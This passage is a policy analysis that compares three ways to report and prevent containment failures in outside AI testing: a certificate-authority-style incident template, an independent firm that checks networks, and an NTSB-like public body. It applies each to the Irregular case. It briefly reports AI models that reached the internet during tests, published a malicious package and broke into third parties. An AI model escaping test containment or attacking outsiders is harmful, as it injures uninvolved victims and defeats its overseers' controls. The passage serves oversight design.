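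Web certificate authorities offer a good model for the report. These companies issue the digital certificates that let a browser check that a website is genuine. An authority that gives a certificate to the wrong person could help a criminal impersonate a bank. Browser makers therefore require authorities to explain their mistakes, usually on a public website where anyone can read and question the account. In 2023 aarongable, in *Draft proposal for overhauling the CCADB Incident Reporting Requirements*, set out a detailed version of the rules for these reports (the CCADB is a database of authorities that browser makers share). The draft asks for:

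- a preliminary report within 48 hours of learning of the incident, a full one within two weeks, and normally an update every week until the case closes
- the number of certificates affected, with a list of them
- a timeline, accurate to the minute, of when the incident began, when the authority learned of it and when it ended
- every contributing cause, when it first arose and how it escaped detection
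- a list of remedies, each with a date for completion.

The template also has a section called "Where we got lucky", for things that limited the harm but can't be relied on next time. An AI evaluator would have plenty to put there. PyPI happened to remove Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, and the stranger who ran the code in AISI's case happened to have isolated it first. Evaluators would often be tempted to leave this section out if it were optional.

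The draft would settle the argument over how Irregular counted the cases. It calls for one report on each distinct matter, and a separate one if investigators find another incident with a different root cause or remedy. Irregular could have reported the open connection as a single issue, as it wanted to, though the invented company's name might have needed a separate report. But the draft requires a list of everything affected, so grouping the cases would not have hidden their number.

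A list of victims raises a confidentiality problem, because a company may not want it publicly known that a model got into its database. The draft addresses a similar problem with email certificates, which can contain personal details, and lets the authority give only the certificate's serial number and hash. An evaluator could identify each victim by a random case number. It should not use a hash of the victim's web address, because anyone could hash all known addresses and look for a match.

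Certificate authorities have stronger reasons to comply than AI evaluators would. If browser makers stop trusting an authority, it has almost nothing left to sell. Authorities also record most website certificates in public logs, so outsiders can catch an authority that under-reports. Under the draft, an outside researcher may open the case before the authority does. In AI testing, the outside log holder would replace the public logs, but only the developers could impose the commercial penalty, by refusing to hire an evaluator that missed a deadline. They might not do so if they preferred to keep the incident private.

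A fixed rule would still help an evaluator that wants to be open, because the evaluator could tell a reluctant customer that disclosure is required. The rule would also prevent an evaluator from confirming only the cases that are already public, which was the option with the smallest loss for the evaluator in some versions of the earlier calculation of when disclosure benefits it.

Irregular could have started work on such a rule itself. In August it promised a white paper on best practices for running these tests, and OpenAI said it would take part. No published version was known by early December 2026. Irregular had already said that organisations should agree in advance how to share evidence such as transcripts, and that it was setting up an internal team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. Both are good ideas, but the internal team would answer to Irregular. A white paper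 by Irregular and its customers could produce a template quickly, but the companies involved would be deciding what they had to admit.

### A separate firm to check the network

In a more expensive design, a separate firm would certify that the test environment was sealed, and an outsider would count the incidents if the seal failed, instead of the evaluator doing both. A common pool would pay for this work, and the pool's administrator would choose the firm, rather than the evaluator or its customer.

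This would be unusual. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared ten kinds of third-party audit in the United States. In all six that used private auditors, the audited company chose and paid the auditor. In the other four, the regulator chose public officials to do the audit. But the paper's evidence favours separating the auditor from the company it audits, as the Gujarat experiment did. For example, car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested favour lenient stations, and a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before.

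Raji and colleagues concluded that a regulator or accreditation body should choose auditors, or that a central fund should pay them. They also recommended an oversight board for auditors and a national system for outsiders to report harm. They were writing about algorithms such as hiring software, where the audit itself is unlikely to hurt a stranger. A complaint system would also have done little at Irregular, because the victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

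*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a pool might operate. Each leading AI company would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05 per cent, which at the time came to between $10 million and $50 million for a large company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose, pay and rotate the assessors, who would have a protected channel for reporting interference. The plan would free a company such as Irregular from depending on its customers for income, but it does not specify who would check the assessors' own networks.

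The pool could easily afford that check. Suppose that a containment check costs $10,000 and evaluators need 500 a year. The total of $5 million would be half of the smallest contribution in the plan. (The price and the number are invented.)

*Frontier AI Auditing* considers insurers, industry levies and funds run by regulators as other sources of money, but recommends none of them yet because there is little evidence on which works best. It calls for progress on the question by the end of 2026. Insurers have good reason to want accurate checks, since they pay if containment fails, but they have much less reason to want the results published.

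Finding out whether a machine can reach the internet is ordinary security work, so a general security firm could do it. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described ordinary security auditing as mature and widely used. A general firm would not be a rival of the evaluator, and it would find it easier to avoid depending on one client, which auditors in other fields often define as getting 10 or 15 per cent of their fees from that client. A common objection is that too few people are qualified, and the same paper estimated that the specialist organisations testing advanced AI for safety had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Those specialists would be needed only to judge whether a model could defeat a barrier that was in place, and the certificate should state whether it covers that.

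Irregular's short deadlines would also be less of an obstacle if the firm inspected the environment before the developer delivered its model. Just before each run, it could then do a check that takes only minutes. A program on every test machine would try to reach several public addresses, and the run would start only if all the attempts failed.

The automatic check matters because certificates go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a certificate should lapse when the conditions behind it change, and Kalkar and colleagues would limit a verifier's finding to the version and conditions it examined. Because Irregular changes the parameters between experiments, a yearly certificate would have little value unless the automatic check confirmed before every run that the network was still closed.

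Surprise visits would add protection against an evaluator that prepares for inspections. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which patients found 205 English hospitals cleaner during inspection periods, and another in which unannounced visits gave better information about care in nursing homes. Suppose an inspector tests ten random machines a month and one machine in 20 has an open connection. The inspector would have about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of finding the fault on each visit, and about a 95 per cent chance over six visits.

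Rotating the firms that do these checks should also be easier than rotating model evaluators. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence on rotation, because an auditor who leaves takes their knowledge of the client with them. A firm testing connections needs much less of that knowledge than one judging what a new model can do.

If a certified network leaked, the firm that certified it would have a reason to find few incidents, or to blame something its certificate did not cover. It would be reviewing its own work, as Irregular did. The pool's administrator should therefore assign a different firm to count the incidents. This would cost little extra, because counting is necessary only after a failure.

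### A public body with power over restarts

In the most expensive design, a public body would receive every incident report, investigate the serious cases and decide when testing could resume. Unlike METR, it would not need an invitation, and it could require an evaluator to hand over configuration records and correspondence.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows how such a body could use a company's expertise without letting the company judge itself. After a plane crash, the board invites the manufacturer, the airline and others to join the investigation as "parties". They send engineers who know the aircraft, but may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. The parties help gather the facts and can propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and the board decides the probable cause. Under this arrangement, Irregular's engineers would explain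 the network to investigators but would not decide whether nine cases were one incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something similar for audits, in which the audited developers could correct factual errors and have their objections recorded but would not control the conclusions.

The board also publishes far more than most AI companies do. It releases all the facts by default, with a short list of exceptions such as cockpit recordings, according to *Tensions persist, including security, transparency, and blame*, part of a report on a workshop about applying the NTSB's methods to cybersecurity. The workshop's participants disagreed about whether this would suit security incidents, and the report suggests public findings with classified appendices. For AI tests, the public findings could include the dates, causes and number of victims, while the appendix could include the victims' names,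 details of unreleased models and anything that would help an attacker.

Workshop participants also found a conflict between assigning blame and learning from mistakes, and none could offer a system that did both. The NTSB concentrates on learning. It cannot fine anyone, and US law keeps its conclusions out of civil claims for damages, although people who sue can still use investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI evaluators would make their lawyers less afraid of frank explanations without depriving victims of evidence.

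Power over restarts would fit badly with the job of investigating failures. An evaluator loses money every day that it cannot run tests, so an investigator who controlled restarts could impose a serious penalty. If a network failed again after the body had cleared it, the body would also be investigating its own decision. In aviation, the NTSB only makes recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether aircraft may fly. The NTSB became fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airlines. The duties should be split in the same way for AI, or a fixed rule should let testing resume as soon as an outside firm confirms that the network is sealed. The body that controls restarts also should not buy tests, given the conflict of interest at Pirbright, or run them, as AISI does.

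Strict rules might discourage outside testing, which is still mostly voluntary. A developer that risked a public investigation by hiring Irregular might prefer to test its models privately or do fewer tests. Applying the same rules to developers' own tests would partly address this by removing the advantage of keeping tests in-house. The Hugging Face break-in started in OpenAI's own environment, so there is no safety argument for exempting in-house tests. Some outside scrutiny is also becoming compulsory. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will require large developers to have independent yearly audits of their catastrophic-risk assessments from 2028, though these audits might not include hacking tests.

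Confidential reports of near misses could also help. US aviation has a separate system that receives about 100,000 such reports a year and quickly removes identifying details, so that no one can later subpoena them. For an AI evaluator, a near miss would be an open connection that no model had used. According to the workshop report, lawyers worry less about near misses because a safeguard worked and there is little to sue over. Confidentiality should end once a model has reached a real victim, because it would then protect the evaluator at the victim's expense.

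Legislators could add these duties to existing or proposed laws. Kalkar and colleagues explain that California's SB 813 lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. The state could require organisations to report containment failures as a condition of designation. But no developer has to use a designated organisation, so an evaluator that disliked the condition could choose not to apply. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would have more force because it would require large developers to get an assessment every six months from an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce. An evaluator that hid a failure could then lose its licence and much of its work.

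*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Such a body could discipline an evaluator for a misleading incident report. The proposal is mainly about the quality of audits of developers, so it leaves open who would warn the victims of a failed test and how quickly, and who could stop other tests on the same machines.

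Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was developing a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment incidents in training, evaluation and deployment. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has limits and that expanding current laws would be more durable. A framework limited to misalignment might also miss the fault at Irregular, since OpenAI attributed its case there to a misconfiguration.

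### The Irregular case replayed

To compare the designs, suppose that each had been in force since the start of 2026, with deadlines adapted from the certificate authorities' draft. Whoever first learned of a containment failure would have 48 hours to tell the other organisations running the test and, depending on the design, the log holder, the pool's administrator or the public body. Irregular would then have two weeks to publish a full report. The draft has no equivalent of a warning to victims, so we add a rule that anyone who identified an affected party would have 24 hours to contact it.

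In the table, "by" marks a deadline that follows from these rules, and "likely" marks an inference about what people would have done or found.

| | What happened | Copied logs and fixed report | Separate firm | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the open connection | Anthropic, July 23 | Anthropic, July 23; log holder's alarm, January (likely) | The firm, January (likely) | Anthropic, July 23 |
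| Irregular learns of it | July 27 | By July 25 | January (likely) | By July 25 |
| Anthropic contacts its first three affected parties | July 27 | By July 25 | No break-ins (likely) | By July 25 |
| OpenAI learns of its case | July 29 | July 27 (likely) | No case (likely) | July 27 (likely) |
| Public learns the number of cases | No total from Irregular; nine known after Google's confirmation in mid-September | Eight, by August 8 (likely) | A failed check in a yearly total | Eight or nine, late August (likely) |
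| Outsider explains why the connection was open | Not by early December | No | Partly, January (likely) | 2027 (likely) |

The deadlines are the most certain part of the replay. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by a Friday but didn't warn Irregular and the affected parties until the following Monday. The rules would have required those warnings by Saturday. Both companies and the public body would need weekend staff to comply, but a two-day delay matters when someone's passwords have been stolen.

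The total of eight depends on how quickly Irregular could search. By its own account, it told the affected developers in late July, within days of hearing from Anthropic. At that speed, it could have listed three cases at Anthropic, three at Google and one each at OpenAI and Meta well before August 8. Readers would have learned of a fourth customer about five weeks before Google confirmed its involvement, even if the report used a code in place of Google's name. The January break-in would have been missing, because Anthropic did not find it until later in August, but a weekly update could have added it.

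It is less certain that a separate firm would have found the fault in January, though the evidence is fairly good. The models used an open path, and Irregular's chief executive has said that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests. But nobody outside Irregular knows whether the connection was always open. If staff sealed the network for an inspection and opened it afterwards, only the automatic check before each run would have caught the fault. It is even less certain that the log holder's alarm would have gone off, because Irregular has not published how traffic left its network.

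The public body would probably have been the best at explaining the failure, but also the slowest. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, which here would have meant late August, and often takes more than a year to finish an investigation. But on July 25 the public body could have stopped every customer's tests on the affected machines. By then Anthropic had stopped only its own tests, and Irregular did not yet know that anything was wrong.

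The public body on its own would not have prevented any of the nine cases, because it would have heard of the fault only when Anthropic did. The automatic check before each run would probably have prevented all nine at a small fraction of the cost. Paying for the most expensive design would not remove the need for this check, because investigating a misconfiguration is a different job from preventing one.

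Neither the check nor the alarm would have helped in AISI's July test, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose. A separate firm would have had to review the test plan, and might have asked why nobody was watching the test live or why the prompt set no rules for using the internet. The fixed report would have changed little, since AISI published most of what the template requires within a week of noticing the problem. A restart rule would have mattered more. AISI still had security work to finish on October 1, and under the third design someone other than AISI would have decided whether testing could resume before then.
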